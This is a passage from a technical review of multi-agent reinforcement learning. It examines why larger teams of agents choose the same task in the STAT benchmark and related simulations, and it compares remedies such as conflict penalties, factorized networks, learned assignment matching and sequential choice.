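With five training runs, a study can detect only large differences. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) estimates how many runs a study needs to detect a real difference 80 per cent of the time. Five to ten runs per method are enough if the two methods' means are two standard deviations apart. Detecting a gap of one standard deviation takes about 20 runs, and detecting half a standard deviation takes about 100.

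With five agents on the small map, VDN's return was about four standard deviations above QTRAN's, so five runs were more than enough to detect the difference. VDN was only about half a standard deviation above QMIX, and confirming that gap would take about 100 runs. With nine agents on the large map, VDN's return was about one standard deviation above QTRAN's, a gap that five runs would often be too few to detect.

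*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) gives an example of such a miss. It compares two versions of a single-agent learning algorithm. Five runs of each showed no significant difference, but with ten runs of each, the average scores were 3,690 and 5,323, a significant difference (p = 0.0037). VDN or QMIX may therefore be modestly better than the other, even though the difference between them was not significant.

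The order on the large map also depends on when the researchers measure return. At the final evaluation, QTRAN had gained least from four more agents. But measured by each run's highest return during training, it gained most, with 38 points compared with 31 for VDN and 32 for QMIX. The highest return overstates performance because it is the best of about 2,000 evaluations, some of which will be lucky. Still, both measures are reasonable, and a ranking that reverses between them is weak evidence.

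#### Tuning

Cardei and colleagues tried two learning rates, 0.0003 and 0.001, and two exploration schedules, lasting 20 or 40 per cent of training. They searched at three problem sizes and kept the combination with the best average return late in training. VDN, QMIX and QTRAN all ended up with a learning rate of 0.001 at every size. This was the highest rate tried, so a higher one might have suited some of them better. They also did not tune the weights on QTRAN's extra losses, which control how strongly training pushes the agents' choices to agree with the team's value.

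The exploration schedule makes the smaller comparison harder to interpret. VDN used the 20 per cent schedule with both three and five agents, but QMIX and QTRAN used 20 per cent with three and 40 per cent with five. The changes in QMIX and QTRAN therefore combine the effect of two more agents with that of exploring for 800,000 timesteps instead of 400,000. The longer schedule gave the highest return in the search, so it probably didn't lower their returns. However, conflicts were not a criterion in the search, and a schedule that raises return could still leave more of them.

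This weakens the evidence that VDN used the extra agents better than QTRAN on the small map. QMIX and QTRAN, however, had the same learning rate and exploration schedule at each team size, so those settings can't explain why QTRAN's conflicts rose faster than QMIX's. On the large map, each method kept its settings when the team grew from five agents to nine.

#### Two team sizes per map

Each method has results for only two team sizes on each map, too few to tell whether an added agent's contribution falls steadily or drops suddenly beyond some size. The results from the two maps can't be joined into one curve either, because the maps and the number of tasks differ, and the methods trained for two million timesteps on the small map and 20 million on the large one.

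Adding agents also reduced the number of tasks per agent, from 4 to 2.4 on the small map and from 5 to 2.8 on the large one, so even perfectly coordinated agents would have had more trouble sharing the work evenly at the end of an episode. A central planner's throughput at each team size would show how much of the shortfall was avoidable, but none of the nine methods provides that reference.

### Do the theories fit?

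QTRAN had the most conflicts and QMIX showed no clear advantage over VDN, even though QTRAN can represent the widest range of team values and VDN the narrowest. That range therefore does not seem to be the main limit. Son and colleagues found QTRAN superior in random games with only nine joint actions to learn. STAT has far more joint actions and gives agents few chances to try them, so what a method can learn from limited experience may matter more there than what it could represent in principle.

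QTRAN's reliance on penalties during training is a plausible weak point. Son and colleagues later modified QTRAN into QTRAN++, which they reported was substantially more stable and performed better. This suggests that QTRAN's weak results elsewhere came at least partly from how it learns.

More training did not close the gap in STAT. With five agents, QTRAN's forced idling was 1.7 times VDN's both after two million timesteps on the small map and after 20 million on the large one. This makes it less likely that QTRAN just needed a little more time, but slow learning is still possible because the larger problem may have needed the extra training.

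Another possible cause is that QTRAN's conditions require equally good assignments to be tied, and agents that break ties in the same way would pick the same task. QTRAN's conflicts did tend to involve more agents. It lost about 1.7 turns per conflict with five agents on the small map, compared with 1.3 for VDN, and about 2.6 with nine agents on the large map, compared with 2.1 for VDN.

But any method whose agents don't use their agent numbers would produce the same pattern. Independent Q-learning has none of QTRAN's conditions, and it had even more conflicts per task with nine agents (0.44). The large pile-ups could therefore come from ties or from poor training.

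VDN's results fit the argument that agents can settle on a convention without correctly learning the value of every joint action. QMIX can form conventions in the same way, which would explain why the two performed similarly. A simpler explanation is that QMIX's mixing network adds little in STAT.

Nobody has tested any of these explanations directly in STAT. Cardei and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational, and the methods differ in several ways. Bhustali and colleagues tested two possible causes of a pattern in their maintenance study, where separate choice cost more in systems with more redundancy. The pattern remained after they removed the fixed charge for sending out a crew and varied the penalty for failure, so neither cost alone could account for it.

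Similar experiments could distinguish between the explanations for QTRAN's extra clashes. If ties are the cause, most of those clashes should happen at the first timestep, when all the agents are in the same place. Recording when each clash happens would test this. If training is the cause, agents trained with QTRAN++ should clash less often than agents trained with QTRAN on the same maps.

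## Does the same pattern appear in other tasks and larger teams?

Adding agents causes problems in other tasks too, but often for a different reason than in STAT. Robots in a small space block each other's way, self-interested agents fail to take turns, and agents that share a reward have a noisier signal to learn from. Only some of these problems reduce the group's overall performance. Most of the studies also changed the task along with the number of agents, so the effect of team size is hard to isolate.

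### Robots that block each other

Agents in STAT can pass through one another, so crowding never slows them down. Real robots take up space and can get in each other's way. *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, which covers robots that forage, collecting objects and bringing them home, notes that a task may have an optimal group size, beyond which interference outweighs the benefits of working in parallel. *Towards Swarm Calculus* (2012) fitted a model of cooperation and interference to foraging data and used it to estimate each robot's efficiency.

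Atasoy Bingöl, Töpfer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots*, simulated the same task with and without collisions. The robots had to decide whether a floor of 36 by 36 tiles was mostly black or mostly white. Each robot wandered around, sampled the tiles beneath it and formed an opinion, and the group decided by majority vote. When the robots could overlap, accuracy kept rising with group size. When they had to avoid each other, a robot that came too close to another turned on the spot and gathered no new samples until its path was clear. In that case, accuracy rose up to about 10 to 15 robots and slowly declined in larger groups.

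Atasoy Bingöl and colleagues fitted these results with the Universal Scalability Law, a formula from parallel computing:

C(n) = n / ( 1 + α(n − 1) + βn(n − 1) )

Here C(n) is the performance of n robots relative to one, α measures competition for shared resources, and β measures the cost of interference between pairs. With α alone, performance levels off near 1/α. If β is positive, performance eventually falls, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of robots. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best group size:

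n* = √( (1 − α) / β )

For a floor with 52 per cent of its tiles in one color, the fitted values are α = 0.6376 and β = 0.0021, which put the peak at 13 robots. Across the five tested floors, the peak ranges from about 13 to about 29 robots and is highest on the easiest floor.

The decline beyond the peak is small. On the 52 per cent floor, the fitted accuracy rises from 53 per cent for one robot to 73 for five and 76 for 13, then falls to 74 for 29. The fit is typically off by about three percentage points, so the curve is stronger evidence that adding robots stops helping than that it does harm.

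This experiment isolates the effect of group size well, because the arena, the task and the robots' rules stayed the same. But it measured the accuracy of a decision rather than the number of finished tasks. It also can't show whether training would reduce the blocking, because the robots followed fixed rules.

Clashes in STAT also increase with the number of pairs, but each one does less harm because a contested task leaves the list after one timestep. In a small arena, two robots can block each other repeatedly.

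### Two and four robots in a warehouse

Cardei and colleagues also trained agents in Robotic Warehouse, a simulation in which robots carry requested shelves along shared aisles to delivery points. Each robot sees only part of the warehouse. The researchers ran MAPPO and IPPO with two and four robots in the "tiny" layout, and with four robots in the larger "small" layout. Every team trained for 40 million timesteps, in episodes of 500 timesteps.

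The table gives averages over five training runs with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The blocked-move rate is the share of attempts to go forward that left the robot where it was. Inactivity is the share of actions in which a robot chose to do nothing.

| Layout and team | Method | Deliveries per episode | Blocked moves | Inactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, 2 robots | MAPPO | 3.4 ± 5.1 | 1.0% ± 0.7 | 2.3% ± 5.8 |
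| | IPPO | 2.7 ± 1.7 | 1.4% ± 2.4 | 0.0% |
| Tiny, 4 robots | MAPPO | 4.7 ± 6.2 | 2.1% ± 1.2 | 6.7% ± 14.4 |
| | IPPO | 18.5 ± 12.7 | 2.9% ± 0.5 | 0.0% |
| Small, 4 robots | MAPPO | 0.1 ± 0.3 | 0.2% ± 0.1 | 19.0% ± 52.5 |
| | IPPO | 2.7 ± 1.9 | 2.3% ± 2.3 | 0.0% |

In the tiny layout, doubling the team size doubled the average rate of blocked moves with both methods. As in STAT, the team did no less work despite the added interference. Deliveries rose by 38 per cent with MAPPO and almost sevenfold with IPPO.

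Most of these changes are uncertain because the intervals are so wide. MAPPO's five runs with two robots differed so much that the interval includes negative numbers of deliveries, which are impossible. MAPPO's increase in deliveries could easily be noise, and so could the rise in blocked moves with either method. IPPO's increase in deliveries is probably real, because its two intervals don't overlap, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

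The extra labor from doubling the number of robots can't alone explain a sevenfold increase. One possible reason is that four robots may start learning sooner, because rewards are rare in this task and four robots exploring at random will make a delivery by chance more often than two. The two versions may also differ in the number of shelves on request, in which case team size was not the only change. The layout also mattered. With IPPO, four robots in the small layout made about as few deliveries as two robots in the tiny one.

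#### Why few blocked moves can be a bad sign

With four robots in the small layout, MAPPO had by far the lowest rate of blocked moves, but it averaged only 0.12 deliveries per episode. Robots get in each other's way when they head for the same aisles and delivery points, so those that stand still or wander away from the work rarely meet.

These MAPPO teams were inactive 19 per cent of the time on average over five runs, with an interval of ±52.5. That is possible only if one run accounts for nearly all the inactivity. The robots in that run must have done nothing about 95 per cent of the time, while those in the other four were almost never inactive. But those four teams must also have averaged less than one delivery per episode.

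A low failure rate can be misleading in the same way in Level-Based Foraging, the other established benchmark that Cardei and colleagues used. Agents collect food on a grid, and some items require several agents to load them together. With three agents that could see the whole grid, QMIX failed on 21 per cent of its attempts to load food and MAPPO on 56 per cent. But QMIX collected an average of 0.16 of the three food items, while MAPPO collected 2.96.

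### Why the foraging results don't isolate team size

In foraging, some methods seem to collapse when a third agent joins. When the agents could see the whole grid, independent Q-learning's return fell from 0.99 with two agents to 0.30 with three, and QMIX's fell from 0.44 to 0.03. MAPPO's stayed at 0.98.

However, the two versions differ in more than the number of agents. The two-agent version has an 8 by 8 grid with two food items and uses the benchmark's cooperative setting. The three-agent version has a 10 by 10 grid with three items and doesn't use that setting. The amount of training also differed.

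Another comparison suggests that these other differences matter. Three agents using independent Q-learning earned a return of 0.63 when they could see only part of the grid, twice what they earned when they could see all of it. Both cases had the same number of agents and the same grid size, so a low return with three agents isn't necessarily caused by adding the third.

Foraging would be a poor test of duplicate choices even with everything else held constant, because agents sometimes have to go to the same item to collect it.

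### Taking turns at a single prize

Near the end of a STAT episode, free agents can outnumber the remaining tasks, so some have to wait. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme version of this problem that they call the Honey-Jar Game, in which any number of agents compete for one prize in each episode.

All agents start two steps from the prize, and in each round each agent either moves one step closer or stays put. The episode ends when at least one agent arrives. An agent that arrives alone earns 100. If several but not all of the agents arrive together, each gets a small reward, such as 100/n for n agents. If all arrive together, they get nothing. Each agent keeps its own reward, so the best fair arrangement is to take turns.

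Papadopoulos and colleagues measured turn-taking over every stretch of n consecutive episodes. Let Yₗ be the number of agents that arrived in episode l, τ the total number of arrivals in the stretch, and f the number of different agents that arrived at least once. Their main score for a stretch is

[ Σ (n − Yₗ) / ( n(n − 1) ) ] × (f / τ)²

The bracketed term falls when agents arrive together, and the other factor falls when the same agents keep arriving. If every agent wins alone exactly once, the score is 1. If one agent wins every episode alone, the bracketed term is still 1, but f is 1 and τ is n, so the score is 1/n².

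Independent Q-learners were trained in groups of two to ten and compared with agents that moved at random. The learners in the table could observe who had won the previous episode. The last column gives the score if one agent took every prize.

| Agents | Chance of a single winner under random play | Random play | Q-learning | Change from random play | One agent always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
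| 2 | 82% | 0.486 | 0.322 | −34% | 0.250 |
| 3 | 68% | 0.359 | 0.142 | −60% | 0.111 |
| 5 | 48% | 0.243 | 0.062 | −74% | 0.040 |
| 8 | 28% | 0.147 | 0.047 | −68% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.111 | 0.048 | −57% | 0.010 |

The learners took turns less well than random agents at every group size. With up to five agents, they scored only a little more than a group in which one agent always wins. The gap between the learners and random agents is widest at five agents. The smaller gap at ten agents isn't evidence of better coordination, because random play also gets worse as the group grows and more agents arrive together, which leaves the learners less room to score below it.

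More training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Groups of ten trained for about 385,000 episodes, compared with 1,000 for pairs. Scores rose while the agents were still exploring, then fell below the random level as they explored less. Their random actions had spread the wins among them, and they learned no other way to do this. A deep Q-network did no better in a test with three agents, scoring 0.126.

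#### How a fairness score misses the problem

A common fairness measure divides the smallest total reward by the largest, leaving out agents that earned nothing. With five agents, the learners scored 0.96 out of 1 on this measure, even though their turn-taking was 74 per cent worse than chance.

Suppose two of five agents earn 5,000 each and the other three earn nothing. The ratio is 5,000/5,000 = 1, because it leaves out agents that earn nothing. Including them would make the ratio zero whenever one agent earns nothing, however evenly the others share. The ratio also doesn't depend on the order of wins, so it is 1 whether three agents each win 1,000 episodes in a row or take turns winning.

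#### How far this applies to a team

A group can have a low turn-taking score and still earn the most it can, as happens when one agent wins every episode alone. With a shared reward, as in STAT, it wouldn't matter which agent won each episode, as long as only one did. Unlike teammates in STAT, the self-interested learners also have a reason to race for the prize.

Some of the learners also had no way to take turns, because they observed only the current positions. Every episode starts from the same positions, so agents with fixed, deterministic policies would produce the same winner every time, although Papadopoulos and colleagues write that perfect rotation was possible for these agents too. The agents in the table knew the previous winner, so they give a fairer test. All the experiments used a single set of learning parameters, so agents might do better with other settings.

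### Noise from a larger team

Each additional teammate also adds noise to what an agent learns from a shared reward. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, examined how fast this noise grows in policy-gradient methods, the family that includes MAPPO and IPPO. For N agents, the variance of each agent's update is roughly

σ²_self + (N − 1) σ²_others

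where σ²_self comes from the agent's own random choices and σ²_others from those of one teammate.

Yang and Liu measured this variance in a one-step game where N agents each choose one of N resources. The team receives a penalty of x²/c for each resource, where x is the number of agents on it and c is its capacity. If every capacity is 1, two agents add 4 to the team's penalty when they choose the same resource and 2 when they choose separate ones.

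The agents followed fixed random policies, so they were not learning to avoid each other. The variance rose from 8.9 with five agents to about 5,700 with 1,500, a 640-fold increase for 300 times as many agents. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples averaged, so the largest team would need about 640 times as much data as the five-agent team for an equally precise update.

Noise makes any joint behavior slower to learn, whether agents need to spread out or work together. This is a different failure from choosing the same task, and removing the noise wouldn't prevent clashes caused by tied values.

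#### Dispatching jobs to servers

Yang and Liu reduce the noise by giving each agent an extra learning signal based on a model of how the work should be spread. In the resource game, the model assigns each resource a target load in proportion to its capacity. The signal is the difference between the actual and target loads on the agent's chosen resource, so an agent that joins a crowded resource learns directly that the choice was poor. The variance of this signal levels off at about 2 once there are 100 agents.

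The DG-PG method was also tested on a simulated computing cluster where agents send incoming jobs to servers. The shared reward penalizes long queues and energy use, so values closer to zero are better. With two agents, DG-PG, MAPPO and IPPO performed about equally well. The table shows results for larger teams, with ± marking the standard deviation over five training runs.

| Agents | DG-PG | MAPPO | IPPO |
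|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −10.97 ± 0.38 | −21.63 ± 0.77 | −23.04 ± 0.29 |
| 10 | −9.69 ± 0.23 | −29.40 ± 2.07 | −28.71 ± 2.81 |

MAPPO and IPPO fell far behind DG-PG even though they trained for 500 episodes and DG-PG trained for 200. This is consistent with noise from teammates holding them back, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The number of servers and the flow of jobs grew with the number of agents, so each agent also had more options to choose from. DG-PG had information about good server loads that the other methods lacked.

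In about 20 training runs with only two or five agents, Yang and Liu could not get MAPPO or IPPO to learn competitive policies on this task with ordinary neural networks, so they used simpler linear models for all three methods in the comparison.

This test also differs from STAT because the work grows with the team, so each dispatcher still has about the same number of jobs. In STAT, adding agents leaves fewer tasks for each.

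DG-PG still worked with up to 1,500 agents, and at every size it nearly reached its final performance within ten episodes on average. At 1,500 agents it scored −10.41, compared with −29.01 for random dispatch. A central rule that sends each job to the fullest server with enough room scored slightly worse than DG-PG, at −10.66.

The setup helped these large teams avoid bad combinations of choices. In teams of 50 or more, each agent chose only a group of servers, and a fixed rule then picked a server within it. With 1,500 servers, the agents chose among 75 groups of 20. Two agents that chose the same group lost nothing as long as it had room for both jobs, unlike agents that choose the same task in STAT.

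## What keeps added agents from choosing the same task?

Designers can make agents less likely to choose the same task by changing the team's reward, its network or the way its agents choose. If they change only the reward or the network, two agents can still pick the same task at the same moment. To rule this out, one agent's choice must limit what the others can take, which requires communication or a central step every time agents choose.

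### Penalizing clashes

STAT's ordinary reward contains no penalty for a clash. An agent costs the team 1 point on every timestep unless it completes a task. If the team has completed c tasks by timestep t, completing a task earns

(30 − 0.5⌊t/10⌋)(1 + 0.1c)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For five agents with twelve tasks, this comes to about 30 points for the first task and more than 60 for the last. A clash lowers the return only by delaying work.

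Cardei and colleagues tested whether agents clash because nothing in the reward tells them not to. They retrained FDQN, QMIX and independent Q-learning (IQL) with five agents and twelve tasks, using the reward

r_train = r_task − λF

where F is the number of agents forced to idle at that timestep. They compared λ = 0 with λ = 1, kept everything else the same, and scored both versions on the task reward alone. In the table, the rates without the penalty are calculated from the other two columns.

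| Method | Conflict rate without penalty | Conflict rate with penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDQN | 0.097 | 0.076 | −22.4% |
| QMIX | 0.141 | 0.124 | −11.7% |
| IQL | 0.243 | 0.233 | −3.8% |

Forced idling fell too, but the return changed by less than 0.4 per cent for every method.

With the penalty, IQL's conflict rate went from about 2.5 times FDQN's to 3.1 times. That gap should have narrowed if the missing incentive were the main reason the methods differ. Most conflicts also remained under all three methods, so incentives seem to be a minor cause at this size of penalty.

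However, the penalty was small. QMIX's five agents lose four or five turns per episode, so a penalty of 1 per lost turn reduces a return of 500 by only about 1 per cent. A larger λ might prevent more clashes. STAT's rules keep agents from avoiding the penalty by standing still, because a free agent has to choose whenever a task is open. Where agents can refuse to choose, a large penalty could teach them to do nothing.

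The penalty also lowers the whole team's reward, so it affects even agents that didn't clash. This may be why the penalty helped IQL least, since IQL can't separate an agent's contribution from its teammates'.

*A Local Information Aggregation based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lv, Lei and Yi, 2024) uses a more targeted signal for robot swarms. Each task has room for a limited number of robots, and part of a robot's reward depends on how much room is left at the task it has chosen. If too many robots have already reached that task, this part becomes a penalty that grows with the excess. Each robot also sees which tasks its neighbors last chose, and it can change its choice until it arrives. Robots must communicate when they choose, but only with their neighbors, so the amount each robot communicates need not grow with the swarm.

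### One network with a head for each agent

The factorized deep Q-network (FDQN) had the fewest conflicts in the penalty experiment, although its design doesn't rule them out. Cardei and Doryab developed it in *Factorized Deep Q-Network for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Victim Tagging* (2025) for the emergency simulation that later became STAT.

A single network takes the whole state as input and passes it through two shared layers. It then splits into one output head per agent, and each head scores that agent's m + 3 actions, where m is the number of tasks. For five agents and twelve tasks, this network needs 5 × 15 = 75 outputs, while a network with one output per joint action needs 15⁵ = 759,375.

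Like VDN, FDQN computes the team's Q-value as the sum of the agents' values, so each head selects a task without accounting for the others' selections. Two heads can select the same task, and the simulator then has to resolve the conflict. Cardei and colleagues list FDQN as a method with central choice, but it is central only in that one network makes the choice.

Unlike a VDN team whose agents share all their parameters, FDQN has a separate head for each agent, so it can produce different outputs for different agents in the same state without taking their numbers as input. This could make it easier to learn a convention about who goes where, though nobody has tested that separately. FDQN's conflicts still rose significantly from the smaller to the larger team in both of STAT's comparisons.

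### Learning values and matching agents to tasks

Holder and colleagues took the final choice away from the agents. In their method, RL-Enabled Distributed Assignment (REDA), each agent learns how much every task is worth to it, and a matching step then decides who gets what:

1. Agent i estimates Qᵢ(oᵢ, j), the reward it will collect itself if it takes task j now and the team follows its current policy afterwards. Here oᵢ is what the agent observes.
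2. The estimates form a table with one row per agent and one column per task.
3. A solver for the classical assignment problem finds the matching with the highest total value, giving each agent a different task.
4. The agents carry out their tasks, and each learns from its own reward.

Because the solver optimizes the team's total, agents can learn from individual rewards without all choosing the most valuable task. Learning from individual rewards also avoids the noise that teammates add to a shared reward.

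Suppose two robots are choosing between jobs A and B:

| | Reward now, A | Reward now, B | Learned value, A | Learned value, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 6 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| Robot 2 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 6 |

Both robots prefer job A, so both would choose it if they decided separately. Matching on immediate rewards sends robot 1 to B and robot 2 to A, for a total of 5 + 6 = 11 instead of 6 + 3 = 9. But the learned values also include later rewards, and job A would leave robot 1 close to several other jobs. Matching on these values sends robot 1 to A and robot 2 to B, for a total of 12 + 6 = 18 instead of 6 + 8 = 14.

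The matching step also changes what the agents learn. Agent i's target is

yᵢ = rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(oᵢ′, xᵢ′)

where xᵢ′ is the task that the matching would give it at the next timestep. If the table above describes the next state, robot 2's target includes 6, its value for B. Ordinary Q-learning would use 8, its value for A, even though robot 2 won't get A.

If several matchings are equally good, the solver returns one of them, so agents get different tasks even when tied values give them no reason to choose differently. If each agent runs the solver separately, they all need the same table and the same rule for breaking ties.

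#### Starting from a greedy plan

Early in training the learned values are meaningless, but matching agents to tasks by immediate reward already produces a sensible plan. REDA therefore follows this greedy plan with probability ε, which falls to zero during training. On other timesteps it adds random noise to the table of learned values before matching, and the noise shrinks with ε. Both kinds of exploration assign at most one agent to each task, so the agents don't spend training time on joint assignments that break this rule.

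#### Tests with three agents and 324 satellites

Holder and colleagues first tried REDA on a problem with three agents and three tasks, where agent 1's choice determines the next state. If each agent takes the task with its own number, the team earns 6 per timestep, or 60 over ten timesteps. Agent 1 can raise its own reward from 2 to 3 by taking task 2, but this moves the team into a state where the other agents earn almost nothing.

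REDA found the cooperative plan as soon as exploration ended. IQL and IPPO settled on the selfish plan, which gives all three agents different tasks, so avoiding clashes wasn't enough for a good result. COMA, which is designed to isolate each agent's effect on the team's reward, assigned two agents to the same task.

The larger test had 324 simulated satellites and 450 places on Earth that needed internet service. Each satellite considered its ten best tasks and was penalized for switching tasks. It also had to manage its battery, because a satellite that ran out of power received no reward for the rest of the episode. Across five runs, REDA outperformed IQL, IPPO and HAAL by 20 to 50 per cent. IQL and IPPO kept their satellites charged but often sent several to the same task. HAAL, a classical planner that looks several timesteps ahead, made stable assignments, but many of its satellites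 ran out of power.

REDA's matching step guarantees that there are no conflicts, so its higher reward is stronger evidence that the method works than its lack of conflicts. Independent Q-learning (IQL) is the closest comparison, because REDA is a modified form of it and Holder and colleagues gave both methods the same greedy start. But they tested only two team sizes, on very different problems, so the results don't show how REDA's advantage changes as agents are added.

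#### What matching requires

When choosing tasks, the agents must either send their values to a central solver or to one another, or run an auction in which they exchange bids with their neighbors until each has a task. Holder and colleagues found that solving the assignment problem took a trivial share of the total computing time, even with hundreds of satellites.

The method also assumes that the team's reward is a sum of individual rewards, each depending only on the state and that agent's own task. This fails if, for example, two satellites' beams interfere. Even when the assumption holds, the sum of the agents' values equals the team's Q-value only for the current policy's assignment. For other assignments it is an approximation, because an agent's value for a task doesn't depend on which tasks its teammates are assigned.

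REDA follows earlier work on learned assignment. In *A Structured Prediction Approach for Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Carion, Usunier and colleagues trained a scoring model on small problems and used a central solver to assign the tasks. The model also worked on problems with five times as many agents and tasks. In *ALMA* (2022), Iqbal, Costales and Sha trained one policy to allocate agents to subtasks and others to control the agents within each subtask. Other researchers used learned values to match drivers with passengers, including at the ride-hailing company Lyft. Holder and colleagues generalized this approach beyond ride-sharing.

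### Choosing in sequence

Agents can also avoid clashes by choosing one after another, with each agent seeing the earlier choices. Fu and colleagues call this an auto-regressive policy. It writes the probability of a joint action as

π(a₁, …, aₙ) = π(a₁) π(a₂ | a₁) … π(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

with every term also depending on what that agent observes. Each agent still has only its own list of actions, so the number of outputs per agent doesn't grow with the team.

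In the four-agent permutation game, all agents must choose different actions. A sequential policy can have the first agent choose at random from four actions, the second from the remaining three, and so on. Each of the 24 winning assignments then has a probability of 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/24. When Fu and colleagues trained such a policy, it used all 24 assignments.

Agents with separate policies can also avoid clashes in this game without choosing in sequence, but choosing in sequence lets later agents adapt to earlier choices. Suppose two agents have a convention about who takes A and who takes B, and each independently departs from it 10 per cent of the time. They clash when exactly one departs, which happens 18 per cent of the time. If agent 2 sees agent 1's choice and aims for the other task, only agent 2's departures cause clashes, so the rate falls to 10 per cent.

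Fu and colleagues saw a similar division of labor in a StarCraft battle between three allied units and five enemies. The sequential policy spread the three units across the map so that each dealt with one or two enemies. Separate policies never learned to do this. Fu and colleagues showed the spread with pictures of the units' movements and did not measure how often units chose the same target.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that learning to choose in sequence converges more slowly than learning separate policies, particularly in games with many agents. To help the policy learn varied behavior, they randomized the order in which agents chose and trained it on partial sequences as well as complete ones.

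#### A fixed rule for large teams

Agents don't need to learn to avoid clashes if each chosen task disappears from the list before the next agent chooses. Cardei and Doryab tested fixed rules of this kind in simulations where emergency responders tag victims on a map of 100 by 60 units. At each timestep, the simulator activates the responders in random order. Under one rule, each responder picks a random victim that no teammate has chosen, and under another, the nearest such victim. A third rule also lets a responder take over a victim from a teammate who is farther away.

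The table gives the average number of timesteps needed to tag 1,000 victims over 50 runs.

| Responders | Random | Nearest | Nearest, with takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,135 | 1,328 | 1,316 |
| 20 | 2,381 | 411 | 420 |
| 80 | 657 | 218 | 190 |
| 320 | 231 | 152 | 118 |

Under the nearest-victim rule, each fourfold increase in team size speeds up the work by less than the one before. The first makes the team 3.2 times as fast, the second 1.9 times and the third 1.4 times. Added agents therefore contribute less and less even when no two of them choose the same task. One reason is travel time. The longest straight walk across the map takes about 117 timesteps, so the largest team was probably close to the limit that travel sets on speed.

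A team that avoids clashes can still plan poorly. With five responders, choosing victims at random took almost seven times as long as choosing the nearest. Cardei and Doryab found that FDQN outperformed the fixed rules in smaller scenarios but did worse in more complex ones. Simple rules can therefore work better than learning for a large team whose agents can see which tasks are taken.

### How the costs grow with the team

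The next table compares what the remedies require when every agent is free and every task is open, as they are at the start of an episode.

| Remedy | What it needs to choose | 5 agents, 12 tasks | 9 agents, 25 tasks | Can agents still clash? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict penalty | Nothing extra | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| FDQN | Outputs from one network | 75 | 252 | Yes |
| Matching on learned values | Values in a shared table | 60 | 225 | No |
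| Choosing in sequence | Earlier choices that agents must know | 10 | 36 | No, if taken tasks leave the list |

For n agents, the last row is n(n − 1)/2, because the second agent needs information about one earlier choice, the third about two, and so on. If every agent can receive every announcement, n − 1 announcements are enough. The agents still have to wait for one another, so the delay grows with team size.

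These numbers are far smaller than the trillions of joint assignments for nine agents and 25 tasks. Matching can also use a shorter table. Each satellite in the large test needed only eleven values, one for each of its ten best tasks and one for all the rest, so the constellation needed 3,564 values instead of 145,800.

In STAT, VDN's agents lost less than 4 per cent of the team's time to clashes, so preventing every clash could save only about that much, unless it also improved which tasks the agents chose. The satellites had more to gain because they chose again on every timestep and a contested task stayed on the list, so the same clash could continue.

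### When an agent should wait

When there are more agents than tasks, a matching can't give every agent a different task, so some agents need the option to wait. In STAT, letting a surplus agent wait would remove an unavoidable clash from the count but wouldn't save time, because that agent has nothing useful to do either way.

Waiting can save time when a better-placed teammate is about to become free. Suppose one job is left and robot 1 is free but 20 timesteps away from it. Robot 2 will finish its current job in three timesteps and will then be two timesteps away. If robot 1 waits, robot 2 reaches the job in five timesteps instead of 20. STAT doesn't allow this, because robot 1 has to take the job and can't hand it over later.

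The responder simulation gives some idea of how much this restriction could slow a team. Allowing takeovers shortened the work by 1 per cent with five responders and lengthened it by 2 per cent with 20, but shortened it by 13 per cent with 80 and by 22 per cent with 320. Being bound to an early choice may therefore hurt large teams more than small ones, although STAT's teams are much smaller than those that gained most from takeovers.

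Waiting also makes sense if work uses up a limited resource. A satellite in the large test started with 1 unit of power, used 0.2 on each timestep it worked and regained 0.1 on each timestep it charged. It could therefore work for little more than a third of a 100-timestep episode without running out.

Agents can learn to wait if the reward encourages it. Wu, Ghadami and colleagues (2022), in *Task Allocation with Load Management in Multi-Agent Teams*, trained five simulated agents to fight fires and rescue people at two sites. They gave agents a small reward for idling and a penalty for taking a task far below their ability. The agents left about 71 per cent of their capability unused, compared with 2.5 per cent without these incentives, and completed the tasks just as quickly. The 71 per cent figure may overstate the team's spare capacity, because each trial lasted 30 timesteps and agents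 also idled after finishing. Adding a large penalty for moving between sites made the team slower.

Idling did little harm here because the extra agents often had nothing to add. Several agents could work on one task, but their combined ability counted only up to a limit, and a fire could shrink by at most one level per timestep. To find out which agents mattered, Wu and colleagues made one agent idle permanently without retraining the others. In all three teams they tested, the work took no longer without the least important agent, but the team couldn't finish within 30 timesteps without the most important one.
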